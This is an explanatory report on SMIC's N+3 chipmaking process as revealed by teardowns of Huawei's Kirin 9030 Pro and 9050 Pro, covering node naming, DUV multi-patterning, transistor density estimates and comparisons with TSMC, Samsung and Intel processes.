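# SMIC's N+3 chip process: what teardowns show about its density, yield and capacity

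## What is a chip "node", and what does N+3 mean?

N+3 is the most advanced chip-making process of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), mainland China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It first appeared in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. People often put N+3 in the "5nm class", but *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, by Ahmad and Wagner (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls it third-generation 7nm. SemiAnalysis's laboratory had cut the chip open and measured it. Six months earlier, *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), from the Canadian research firm TechInsights, similarly described the process as a "scaled evolution" of SMIC's 7nm-class technology.

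HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, designs the Kirin processors. TSMC, the leading foundry, based in Taiwan, made the best of them until late 2020, when US export controls ended that arrangement and pushed HiSilicon towards SMIC. The US also restricted SMIC. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China*, the department presumes it will refuse a licence for any item "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. *SMIC Details Its N+1 Process Technology* (Shilov, 2020) reported that SMIC had already bought one EUV machine but had not installed it by March 2020.

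According to Zafar (2026), in *ASML May Have Shipped Banned Machine To China Says US Government*, the US Commerce Secretary has since pressed ASML, the Dutch company that builds EUV machines, in several meetings about suspicions that some reached China anyway, and ASML denied it. Because SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones. Chinese fabs can still buy these, though a measure attached to the US Senate's defence bill would ban sales of the most capable DUV type to China, according to @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*.

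### Names without dimensions

A node is a generation of chip-making process, once named after a measurement on the chip. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Moore, traces how that ended. Up to the mid-1990s, the length of a transistor's gate and half the distance between neighbouring wires were roughly the same number, which became the node's name. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, which roughly halved the area each transistor took up (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and so doubled the number that fit. Then chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than everything else. Transistors at the "130nm" node had 70 nm gates. In Intel's 22nm process, introduced in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, half the wire spacing was 40 nm, and the silicon fins were 8 nm wide.

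Node names kept shrinking by convention, sometimes with little improvement in the technology. Bohr, a director of process architecture at Intel, complained in *Let's clear up the node naming mess* that some companies moved to the next name with little or no gain in density. TSMC's "6nm" shows how loose the link between name and technology has become. The company's *2020 Annual Report* describes the process's design rules as "completely compatible" with those of its 7nm process, with the extra density coming from a new cell layout. Gwennap objected in *Nanometer Nonsense* that both leading foundries had let customers advertise 5nm technology as 4nm.

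"5nm-class" is therefore a comparison with the processes that TSMC and Samsung sell as 5nm, and checking it requires comparing dimensions.

### Fins, gates, wires and cells

In a modern transistor, current flows through fins, which are thin upright ridges of silicon. The gate is a strip that crosses over the fins and switches the current on and off. More fins under one gate carry more current but take up more room. Engineers describe the spacing of repeated features, such as fins and gates, by their pitch. This is the distance from a point on one feature to the same point on the next, so it includes the width of one feature and one gap.

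Gate pitch, also called contacted gate pitch or contacted poly pitch, determines how closely transistors sit side by side. It has to fit the gate, the metal contact next to it and the insulating spacer between them. Jones (2022) explains in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* that all three are hard to shrink because a shorter gate leaks current, a narrower contact has more resistance, and a thinner spacer adds unwanted capacitance. A foundry that has trouble shrinking any of these parts ends up with a wide gate pitch.

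Wiring layers lie above the transistors, and engineers number them from the bottom up. M0, the lowest, holds short wires within a cell and the wide rails that supply power. M1 runs at right angles to M0. M2 runs parallel to M0 and is the first layer to carry signals from one cell to another.

The cell here is the standard cell, a small ready-made block that performs one logical function. Designers build a large chip by picking standard cells from a library rather than placing transistors one by one. Every cell in the library has the same height, so the cells tile into long rows. Engineers often measure that height in tracks, the number of M2 wires that fit between the power rails at the top and bottom of the cell. Ahmad and Wagner report a cell height of 252 nm for N+2, SMIC's previous process, and their figures imply an M2 pitch of about 42 nm, so the cell is six tracks high.

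The foundry can shorten a cell by printing the wires closer together, or the designers can shorten it by using fewer wires and fins. The second approach is called design-technology co-optimization (DTCO), in which layout and process change together to save area without shrinking every feature. It matters a lot to a foundry that cannot buy the best printing equipment.

### How DUV prints lines finer than its own limit

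Lithography machines project a pattern through a mask, a kind of stencil, onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon wafer. The finest pattern they can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens gathers. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nm and put water between the lens and the wafer (hence "immersion"), which brings NA to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the quality of the coating and the angle of the light. MKS's *Deep UV Photolithography* gives it a theoretical minimum of 0.25 and treats values below 0.3 as too difficult or expensive for common use. The formula yields a pitch of about 71 nm at a k1 of 0.25 and about 80 nm at 0.28. Semiconductor Digest's *Patterning with Films and Chemicals* puts the practical limit at a half-pitch of around 40 nm, or a pitch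 of about 80 nm, though the most aggressive users reach about 76 nm. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm and print far finer lines in a single exposure.

To get below 76 nm with DUV, a fab has to pattern one layer in several steps. The most direct way is to print and etch one set of lines, shift the wafer slightly, and print a second set in the gaps. The Chip Collective's *How To Write Small and Do Other Things Small Part 2* describes masks whose features are all 82 nm apart, with each exposure offset from the last by a precise amount. The method's weakness is its sensitivity to errors in that offset. If the second exposure lands 3 nm off, every second gap is 3 nm too narrow and the rest are 3 nm too wide.

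Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids a second exposure for the lines:

1. The fab prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of, say, 80 nm.
2. It coats them with a thin, even film.
3. It etches straight down, so that the film survives only on the side walls of the mandrels.
4. It removes the mandrels. Two thin walls, called spacers, now stand where each mandrel stood, at a pitch of 40 nm.
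5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the spacer step, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second film. An 80 nm pitch becomes 40 nm and then 20 nm. SADP reaches about 38 to 40 nm, so anything tighter needs SAQP. The newsletter writer chentfred puts SAQP's minimum pitch at 19 nm in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*.

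The thickness of a film now sets the spacing of the lines, and fabs control film thickness very well. But if a mandrel is slightly too wide or a film slightly too thick, the gaps alternate between wide and narrow. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* calls this variation pitch walking and warns that it can degrade performance, power efficiency or signal integrity. SAQP uses two films, so there are two steps where such errors can occur.

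Spacers also form only long, regular lines, but a circuit needs wires that stop and start, so the fab has to cut the lines with more masks. Each cut must hit one line without touching the next, which leaves a margin of a few nanometres at these pitches. From a patent application that SMIC filed in October 2024, chentfred counts up to five masks for a single SAQP layer, one for the mandrels and up to four to cut or block lines. SAQP also restricts the layout because it naturally produces features in pairs.

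Each added mask requires another round of coating, exposure and etching, which takes more machine time and creates more opportunities for a defect. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* reports that a whole chip needed 30 to 40 masks at 28nm and more than 70 at 14nm and 10nm, and that one EUV step can replace four or five of the older ones. TSMC brought EUV into its 6nm process to improve yield and shorten production time, but SMIC does not have that option. Jones judged in 2022 that DUV could in theory reach 5nm or even 3nm, but with "increasingly restrictive design rules and spiraling costs".

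### From two dimensions to a density

Gate pitch gives the width of a transistor's plot and cell height its depth, so together they allow an estimate of how many transistors fit in a square millimetre. The usual method is the one Bohr promoted. It takes two cells that occur in nearly every design. One is a two-input NAND gate, among the simplest logic circuits, with 4 transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit and includes wiring for tests. The NAND gate gets a weight of 60 percent and the flip-flop 40 percent, to reflect the mix of small and large cells on a typical chip:

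density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors / NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* supplies the sizes. The NAND cell is 3 gate pitches wide, two for its two gates and one for the break that isolates it from the next cell. The flip-flop has 32 transistors in a width of 19 gate pitches. Since both have the same height, the areas reduce to multiples of gate pitch × cell height:

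density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height) = 1.474 / (gate pitch × cell height)

N+2 has a cell height of 252 nm. Ahmad and Wagner describe N+3's 57 nm gate pitch as a 9.5 percent shrink from N+2's, so N+2's gate pitch is 63 nm. Multiplying the cell height by the gate pitch gives 15,876 square nanometres, and dividing 1.474 by that area gives about 93 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²).

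The factor 1.474 holds only for processes that isolate neighbouring cells with a single break. Some older processes use a double break, which adds one gate pitch to every cell and lowers the factor to 1.24. Angstronomics therefore calculates only about 91 MTr/mm² for TSMC's first 7nm process, even though its gates and cells are smaller than N+2's. The N+2 figure assumes single breaks, which Jones found in SMIC's previous process. With double breaks, the same dimensions would give only 78 MTr/mm².

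The formula covers only logic. Memory has its own, much tighter layout. Moore cites a memory array on TSMC's 5nm process with the equivalent of 286 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice what the formula gives for logic on that process. Bohr wanted foundries to report the size of a memory cell separately. The formula also leaves out analog circuits, such as those that handle radio signals, and wiring, except for its effect on cell height. A design can use only as many transistors as the wiring layers above them can connect.

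Density also depends on which cells the designer chooses. Angstronomics measured TSMC's 5nm process at 137.6 MTr/mm² with its dense two-fin cells but only 92.3 MTr/mm² with its faster three-fin cells, about the same as N+2. A comparison between processes is fair only if it uses the densest cells of each.

### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC coined "N+1" for the process that followed its 14nm. In March 2020, Shilov reported, SMIC said that N+1 used 57 percent less power than 14nm, delivered 20 percent more performance and reduced logic area by up to 63 percent. The company insisted that N+1 was not a 7nm technology and aimed it at low-cost chips. Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, called published reports of a 7nm process "incorrect".

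Two years later TechInsights took apart a Bitcoin-mining chip from SMIC and classed the process as 7nm after all. Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* quotes TechInsights' argument, which rested on the height of the standard cells. Jones found that the gate pitch and M2 pitch equalled those of TSMC's 10nm process and the fin pitch was larger, so on line spacing alone N+1 would have been a 10nm process. But the cells were only six tracks high and used single breaks, which brought the density to 89 MTr/mm², very close to the first 7nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Jones settled on "7nm 'class'".

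N+2 became publicly known in September 2023 through Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* calls it SMIC's second-generation 7nm process. TechInsights found that SMIC did not use EUV for N+2, although in 2020 the process had been expected to use it.

The most advanced process in SMIC's company profile on the Shanghai stock exchange's site is 14nm, and Tom's Hardware's *SMIC Removes Mentions of 14nm Node* reports that the company removed even that process from the list of services on its own website. No official roadmap includes a 5nm or 6nm process. Analysts came up with the name "N+3" by continuing the series. According to TechInsights, the talk of 5nm began with industry observers who spent months guessing whether Huawei's next processor would use a 5nm process, a 6nm one or an improved N+2.

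## Which Huawei chips are made on N+3, and how do we know?

Strong evidence links one chip to N+3, the Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor of late 2025. The evidence is weaker for the Kirin 9050 Pro of September 2026, which has two layers of silicon, only one of which appears to be made on N+3. SMIC made Huawei's flagship phone processors of 2023 and 2024 on N+2. Neither SMIC nor Huawei has confirmed that any chip uses N+3, so the attributions come from people who took the processors out of Huawei's devices and examined them. Their work also disproved claims, made between late 2023 and mid-2025, that three Huawei chips used a 5nm process from SMIC.

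### How a laboratory identifies a process

A phone's processor often sits underneath its memory, so someone has to remove the memory to read the markings on the processor's package. These include a model number and a revision number, which help to tell one design from another but are a poor guide to the manufacturing process. The markings in this table come from iFixit's *Huawei’s Kirin 9010 Is a Reality Check for China’s Semiconductor Ambitions* and from TechInsights. The areas come from TechInsights, Ahmad and Wagner, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall*. The Kirin 9010's area is estimated from that of the Kirin 9020, which is 15 percent larger.

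| Chip | Phone | Package marking | Die area | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | Mate 60 Pro, 2023 | Hi36A0, GFCV120 | 107 mm² | N+2 |
| Kirin 9010 | Pura 70, 2024 | Hi36A0, GFCV121 | about 119 mm² | N+2 |
| Kirin 9020 | Mate 70, 2024 | Hi36C0, GFCV110 | 136.6 mm² | N+2 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | Mate 80, 2025 | Hi36D0, GFCV100 | about 140 mm² | N+3 |

The model number changed from Hi36A0 to Hi36C0 while the process stayed the same.

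The laboratory measures the die, the piece of silicon inside the package, photographs it from above and looks for signs of its maker. TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made the Kirin 9000S from "various identifying features on the die", which it did not list publicly. Photographs also let analysts compare the same block on two chips. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 Pro with the Kirin 9020 and found that the two dies were nearly equal in area. The design of the middle CPU cores had hardly changed, but each core was about 22 percent smaller on the 9030 Pro. They attribute most of that reduction to a denser process and the rest to layout. They had not opened a Kirin 9020 themselves, so they relied on a photograph from Kurnal, an analyst who publishes images of dies.

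Such comparisons suggest a new process, but to measure it the laboratory has to cut the die and image its cross-section. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a beam over the exposed surface. A transmission electron microscope (TEM) sends the beam through a very thin slice and resolves finer detail. Ahmad and Wagner used TEM and cut in two directions. A cut across the fins shows fin pitch, cell height and the M0 and M2 wires, and one across the gates shows gate pitch and the M1 and M3 wires.

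Many of Ahmad and Wagner's close-ups cover only 321 or 562 nm of the chip, so what they show depends on where the cut lands. While looking for a second type of standard cell in the graphics processor, they found rows with three fins of one polarity and five of the other, which looked like an unusual logic design. X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies the chemical elements in a sample, showed that the cut had missed the logic and gone through a block of memory next to it. Ahmad and Wagner also warn that their fin measurements come from "a handful of cuts" and that the absolute numbers are approximate.

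Analysts identify a chip's process by comparing its measured dimensions with those of chips they already know. TechInsights' initial results for the Kirin 9000S showed that the die was more advanced than SMIC's 14nm process but had larger features than TechInsights had seen at 5nm. After measuring the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the lower wiring layers, it concluded that the process was 7nm. This gave it a sample of N+2 to compare with each new Kirin. Matching dimensions are strong evidence that a chip uses the same process, but if they differ, analysts know only that the process is different and have to decide what to call it. They had to do this for the first N+3 chip because there was no earlier one to compare it with and SMIC had published no specification.

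### Rumours of a 5nm chip, 2023 to 2025

In late 2023 Huawei listed a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a "5nm" processor called the Kirin 9006C. The processor was a 5nm chip made by TSMC, although Tom's Hardware's *China poised to break 5nm barrier* had presumed that SMIC made it, after the Kirin 9000S had made further advances by SMIC seem likely. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that the die had the same wiring stack and process as the Kirin 9000, Huawei's 2020 phone processor from TSMC. The package was also similar and dated from week 35 of 2020, in late August, so the chip was more than three years old. Bloomberg's report on the teardown, carried by AJOT, notes that this was around the time US sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC. A "5nm" label on a new Huawei product is therefore weak evidence about SMIC unless someone has also established who made the chip and when.

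The Kirin 9010 followed in April 2024, in the Pura 70, which iFixit and Reuters took apart in Shenzhen. The chip's package had the same model number as the Kirin 9000S, with the revision raised by one, whereas a new chip normally gets its own number. iFixit reported a common theory that the Kirin 9010 was a Kirin 9000S revised to improve yield. TechInsights also placed it on N+2. iFixit still expected SMIC to reach a process equivalent to TSMC's 5nm by the end of 2024 or soon after.

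Before the Mate 70 phones came out in late 2024, early rumours gave them a 5nm processor named the Kirin 9100, and Tom's Hardware reports that TechInsights had expected this too. An earlier leak put the chip at 6nm, according to Sohail, in *Huawei Uses SMIC's 7nm Process For The New Kirin 9020*. The phones contained the Kirin 9020, which TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* identifies as another N+2 chip with a changed floorplan. Sohail quotes TechInsights' platform as finding that the Kirin 9020 had the "same minimum features", wiring layers and critical dimensions as the Kirin 9000S. Huawei made room for its new design by making the die 15 percent larger than the Kirin 9010's, without shrinking the transistors.

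The last of these rumours concerned the Kirin X90, the processor in the MateBook Fold laptop of May 2025, and this time people expected N+3 by name. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported N+2 again and inferred that SMIC had probably not yet achieved a 5nm-equivalent process "that can be produced at scale". The identification was sound, but one laptop was not enough evidence for the inference. Chip designers commit to a process long before a product goes on sale, so the use of N+2 mainly reflected what Huawei had thought was available when it designed the X90. Within about six months, Huawei was selling a phone with an N+3 processor.

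The name N+3 was in use before anyone outside SMIC and Huawei could say what it referred to. TechInsights was still writing "5nm (N+3)" in June 2025, before it had examined an N+3 chip. Half a year earlier, Tom's Hardware had described N+3 as a process "believed to be" 6nm-class.

### China blacklists the laboratory

On 9 October 2025 China put TechInsights and its branches on its unreliable entity list. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), they can't trade with China or make new investments there. Organisations and individuals in China are also prohibited from dealing with them, including by sending them data or sensitive information.

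The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused the listed entities, as a group, of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) linked TechInsights' listing to its teardowns, which had revealed both SMIC's progress and Huawei's continued reliance on foreign chips. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert records the order as in force. Despite the order, TechInsights obtained Huawei's next flagship and had analysed it by mid-December.

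### The Kirin 9030

TechInsights announced on 11 December 2025 that SMIC made the Mate 80 Pro Max's processor on its N+3 process. It identified the process from the chip's structure and dimensions in what it called an "exploratory teardown and process analysis". heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* adds that the analysts ground down the chip to examine its transistors. TechInsights' announcement called the chip the Kirin 9030, but a week later the firm wrote that the Mate 80 Pro Max uses only the Kirin 9030 Pro, so its sample was presumably a Pro. heise online describes the plain Kirin 9030 as a derivative made on the same process. Huawei was still using the plain version in the standard Mate 90 in October 2026.

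TechInsights published its conclusion in a free announcement but reserved almost all the evidence for subscribers, including the measured dimensions, the cross-section images, the detailed density comparison with TSMC and Samsung, and its views on yield. It did say publicly that N+3 was denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the leading commercial 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. heise online took this to mean that N+3 most resembled an improved 7nm process, and Tom's Hardware wrote in *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* that it was "not a 5nm-class node".

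On 18 December, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3 more generously, calling its performance "approaching 5nm-class technology" and referring to the process's "rapid maturity". This and the earlier statement can both be true. "Scaled" refers to the size of features, while "performance" normally means speed and power, and a process can approach 5nm while still falling well short of it. But the earlier statement carries more weight because it summarised a comparison of measurements, while the later one appeared in an overview of a whole phone, with no figures for the chip's speed or power.

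TechInsights' later publications support the first statement. In January 2026 it published a floorplan report titled *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series*. The firm had written "5nm (N+3)" the previous June, but used a 7nm label after it had measured the process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (March 2026) examines the structures and materials of the transistors, the wiring and the contacts between them, using SEM and TEM. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* (2026) reconstructs how SMIC builds the chip, including the full set of lithography masks and the patterning method for each layer. In the public summary, TechInsights again describes N+3 as "significantly less scaled" than commercial 5nm. The details in both reports are again available only to TechInsights' customers.

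Another report from March, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026), describes the device as "fully manufactured in China". That can be true of the processor but not of every complete package, because Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory on top of the processor in some phones and memory from the Chinese company CXMT in others.

SemiAnalysis's laboratory opened the Kirin 9030 Pro in 2026 and also classed its process as N+3. Ahmad and Wagner published many of their dimensions and images for free, so outsiders no longer have to trust a firm that sells its evidence to identify the process. They had a commercial reason to look for mistakes, since they present SemiAnalysis as a challenger to TechInsights, which they say had "virtually no credible competition for decades". As a control, they cut open a MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone processor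 made on TSMC's 6nm process, and measured it in the same way. Their cell height and gate pitch for the Kirin 9030 Pro are each 9.5 percent smaller than N+2's. The Kirin 9020 had shown no such change from the Kirin 9000S.

All of the chips identified here are phone processors. In late 2024, Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processor was projected to use N+3 in 2025. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner still wrote that N+3 know-how might reach Ascend chips.

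### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro on 7 September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone. It is the first chip to use LogicFolding, Huawei's method of splitting one circuit across two stacked, bonded dies. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the chip has 55 percent more transistors per square millimetre than the Kirin 9030 Pro, but doesn't name the process node. Huawei says the gain did not depend on conventional shrinking (TechNode, 2026). *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) describes the claimed gain as "at the same process node". Since the Kirin 9030 Pro is made on N+3, this is indirect evidence that the 9050 Pro is too.

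The more direct evidence comes from Geekerwan, a video channel that had a laboratory slice the chip open and then rebuilt its interior as a 3D model. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the teardown found two dies joined copper to copper. Geekerwan attributes the compute die to N+3 and the second die, which holds cache and input/output circuits, to N+2. The chip's major blocks are split between the two dies. In the fastest CPU core, for example, most of the circuits that execute instructions are on the upper die, with their caches directly below. Bùi notes that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the nodes.

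Photographs of the dies are consistent with this. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, covers images that Kurnal Insights released on 30 September. Both dies measure 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 121 mm². The article attributes one die to N+3 and the other to N+2, based on a social-media user's reading of the photographs. Photographs taken from above can show the size and arrangement of blocks, but they are much weaker evidence of the process than measured pitches.

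The attribution is plausible, and it would make sense to reserve the denser process for the logic and put the cache on the older one. But the evidence is weaker than for the Kirin 9030 Pro, which two specialist laboratories measured. As of early December 2026, no analysis of the Kirin 9050 Pro from TechInsights or SemiAnalysis could be found, and Ahmad and Wagner's study predates the chip by three months. Published gate pitches of about 57 nm on the compute die and 63 nm on the other die would largely confirm the attribution.

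## How dense is N+3, and is it a 7nm or a 5nm process?

By the standard formula, N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre of logic. That makes it 22 percent denser than N+2 and 5 percent denser than TSMC's 6nm process, but 18 percent less dense than TSMC's 5nm process. "Refined 7nm" describes it better than "5nm-class", although the first process Samsung sold as 5nm was only about 11 percent denser than N+3.

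### The measurements

The public dimensions come from SemiAnalysis's June 2026 teardown. Ahmad and Wagner cut through all three types of CPU core in a Kirin 9030 Pro and, as a control, a small Arm core in a Helio G99, which is made on TSMC's 6nm process (N6). On the control they measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm, the two dimensions used in the density formula. Both match Angstronomics's figures for TSMC's original 7nm process (N7), whose design rules N6 kept. The fin pitch was slightly off, at 34 nm against the usual 33 nm for N7. The M2 pitch was about 43 nm instead of 40 nm, probably because the wires in that spot were sparse.

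The table adds two commercial 5nm processes, TSMC's N5 and Samsung's first 5nm process, 5LPE. The N5 dimensions come from Angstronomics, which measured microscope images of an Apple A15 processor. The 5LPE dimensions come from WikiChip Fuse's *Samsung 5 nm and 4 nm Update*. The N+2 column is calculated from the percentages by which Ahmad and Wagner say each dimension shrank. N5's M1 pitch is instead calculated from their remark that TSMC fitted three M1 wires to every two gates. All lengths are in nanometres.

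| | N+2 | N+3 | TSMC N6 | Samsung 5LPE | TSMC N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | – | 30–32 | 34 | 27 | 28 |
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 | 216 | 210 |
| M0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | 40 | – | 28 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 | 40 | 34 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 35 |
| Density (MTr/mm²) | 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 | 126 | 137.6 |

The density in the last row is 1.474 divided by the product of gate pitch and cell height. For N+3, that product is 57 × 228 = 12,996 square nanometres, which gives a density of 113.4 MTr/mm².

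The Samsung figure is the least certain. WikiChip Fuse estimated "close to 130" for 5LPE, and WikiChip's reference table lists 126.9, which matches the formula's result for a gate pitch of 54 nm. But the same table lists 5LPE's gate pitch as 57 nm. At that pitch the formula gives 120, and N+3 would be 5 percent less dense than Samsung's process instead of 10 percent.

Measurement error could change N+3's density figure slightly. If the true gate pitch and cell height were both 2 percent smaller than measured, the density would be 118. To match N5, both would have to be 9 percent smaller, which is hard to believe given the result on the control chip. Ahmad and Wagner measured standard cells only in the CPU cores, because their cut through the graphics processor landed in memory. This is a bigger gap in the evidence, since a denser type of cell could exist elsewhere on the die.

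Photographs of whole blocks provide a rough check. The formula predicts that an unchanged circuit would take up 18 percent less area on N+3 than on N+2. From the Kirin 9020 to the 9030 Pro, the fastest core shrank by 21 percent, excluding its private cache. The graphics units shrank by about 28 percent, even though Huawei added ray-tracing hardware. Better layout probably explains the shrinkage beyond 18 percent. TechInsights also ranked N+3 between N+2 and commercial 5nm.

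### Why a finer wire does not beat Intel's 18A

N+3's 32.5 nm M0 pitch is about 10 percent tighter than the 36 nm in Panther Lake, the laptop processors Intel makes on 18A, its most advanced process. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* cites SemiAnalysis as finding that the Kirin 9030 Pro has 10 percent higher transistor density than Panther Lake, but the 10 percent is the difference in wire pitch. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density 38 percent below that of 18A's densest cells, and their figures imply that even Intel's larger, faster cells reach about 164 MTr/mm².

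M0 wires run only inside a cell, so a finer M0 raises density only if it makes the cell shorter. In N+3, the cell's height holds the equivalent of one 55 nm power rail (half at the top, half at the bottom), five signal wires 21.5 to 24 nm wide, and six gaps of roughly 10 nm. These add up to the measured 228 nm, and the rail and one gap take more than a quarter of it. Intel's 18A process routes power through the back of the wafer, which frees the front for signals, so it can use more widely spaced wires and still have denser logic. Tom's Hardware adds that 18A has gate-all-around transistors, a newer type in which the gate surrounds the channel.

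SMIC also used much of the finer M0 pitch to add a signal wire between the rails, going from four in N+2 to five in N+3. The extra wire makes it easier to connect the transistors inside a cell, but it meant that cell height fell by only 9.5 percent while the M0 pitch fell by 19 percent. TSMC made a similar trade between N7 and N5. According to Angstronomics, TSMC's M0 pitch fell from 40 to 28 nm while its cell height fell only from 240 to 210 nm, partly because the number of signal wires rose from four to five.

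### Savings from layout

N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so N+3's 5 percent higher density comes entirely from its shorter cell. One likely reason the cell is shorter is that N+3 places the gate contact, the metal plug that connects a gate to the wiring, directly over the active part of the transistor. This arrangement, called contact over active gate, saves the height that N6 uses by placing the contact beside the active part.

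Both processes make cells shorter by giving each transistor two fins, instead of the three or four used in the first fin-based processes. TSMC also offers faster three-fin cells, but Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin, even in its fastest core. SMIC's fins are slimmer than TSMC's, with a height about 9.5 times their width, compared with 7.8 times on N6. A tall fin carries more current, and a narrow one is easier for the gate to switch off, so this shape recovers some of the performance lost by using fewer fins.

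The third saving comes from the single diffusion break, a one-gate gap that isolates a cell from its neighbour. With double breaks, N+3's density would be only 95 MTr/mm² at the same dimensions. In the formula, the same change accounts for the whole increase from N7 to N6, from 91 to 107.7, because the gate pitch and cell height stayed the same. However, single breaks make a transistor's electrical behaviour depend more on what lies next to it, and SMIC has to control this effect in manufacturing and model it accurately for chip designers.

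Besides changing the layout, SMIC had to print finer features, and N+3 uses quadruple patterning for both the fins and M0. In the CPU cores, the spacing between groups of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nm, which at first suggested an unusual process with two starting pitches. Ahmad and Wagner then added the fin pattern from the memory and found that a single starting pitch of 128 nm explained both patterns. Quadruple patterning divides that by four, which gives a fin pitch of 32 nm. M1 and M2 have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, about as fine as double patterning can go. SMIC left M3 at 44 nm, and the layers from M4 upward have pitches of 80 nm or more.

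### Memory cells

Much of a phone processor's area is taken up by caches, which are made of static memory (SRAM) and are not counted in the logic formula. Ahmad and Wagner happened to cut through an eight-transistor SRAM cell, with an area of 0.0463 square micrometres (µm²). Large caches normally use a smaller six-transistor cell, which Ahmad and Wagner did not measure but estimated at 0.0260 µm² from the dimensions they had. WikiChip lists 0.0262 µm² for Samsung's 5LPE and 0.021 µm² for TSMC's N5. If the estimate is right, N+3's memory cells are about the same size as those of Samsung's 5nm process and about 24 percent larger than TSMC's.

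Cache blocks in the die photographs confirm a large improvement in density over N+2. A 128-kibibyte block of the system cache, which the whole chip shares, shrank by 18 percent, and a block of the fastest core's private cache shrank by 17 percent. Such gains are unusual, because memory has almost stopped shrinking on TSMC's latest processes. But N+2's memory cells were larger than those of other 7nm-class processes, so SMIC was partly catching up.

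### Speed and power

A chip's speed and power use are hard to attribute to its process, because they also depend on the design of the processor cores. No published test has compared the same core made on N+3 and on a commercial 5nm process.

The closest comparison is with Apple's M1 of 2020, which TSMC made on N5. At a similar power of about 4.5 W, the M1's fast core is 57 percent faster in integer calculations than the Kirin 9030 Pro's, according to Ahmad and Wagner. It does 35 percent more work per clock cycle, so its clock speed is about 16 percent higher (1.57 / 1.35 = 1.16). Work per cycle depends mainly on core design, although a wide core takes up less area on a denser process. The higher clock speed at similar power probably owes more to the process. So N+3 seems to trail N5 in speed, but by much less than 57 percent.

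Comparisons with current phones exaggerate the gap even more. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20 percent faster than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 W, compared with 4.5 W for Huawei's. That difference reflects both Apple's design and TSMC processes newer than N5.

A comparison with Huawei's previous chip is a better guide to the change from N+2 to N+3, and the results are mixed. The fastest core runs at 2.75 GHz, up from 2.5 GHz. The middle cores do 17 percent more integer work per cycle, but they use so much more power that their integer efficiency fell by 7 percent. Their floating-point efficiency rose by 16 percent. The smallest cores became more efficient at both kinds of work. Neither the middle nor the smallest cores could hold their rated top speed, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to heat, power or stability. These results are not good evidence that N+3 has 5nm-class power consumption.

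### The case for each label

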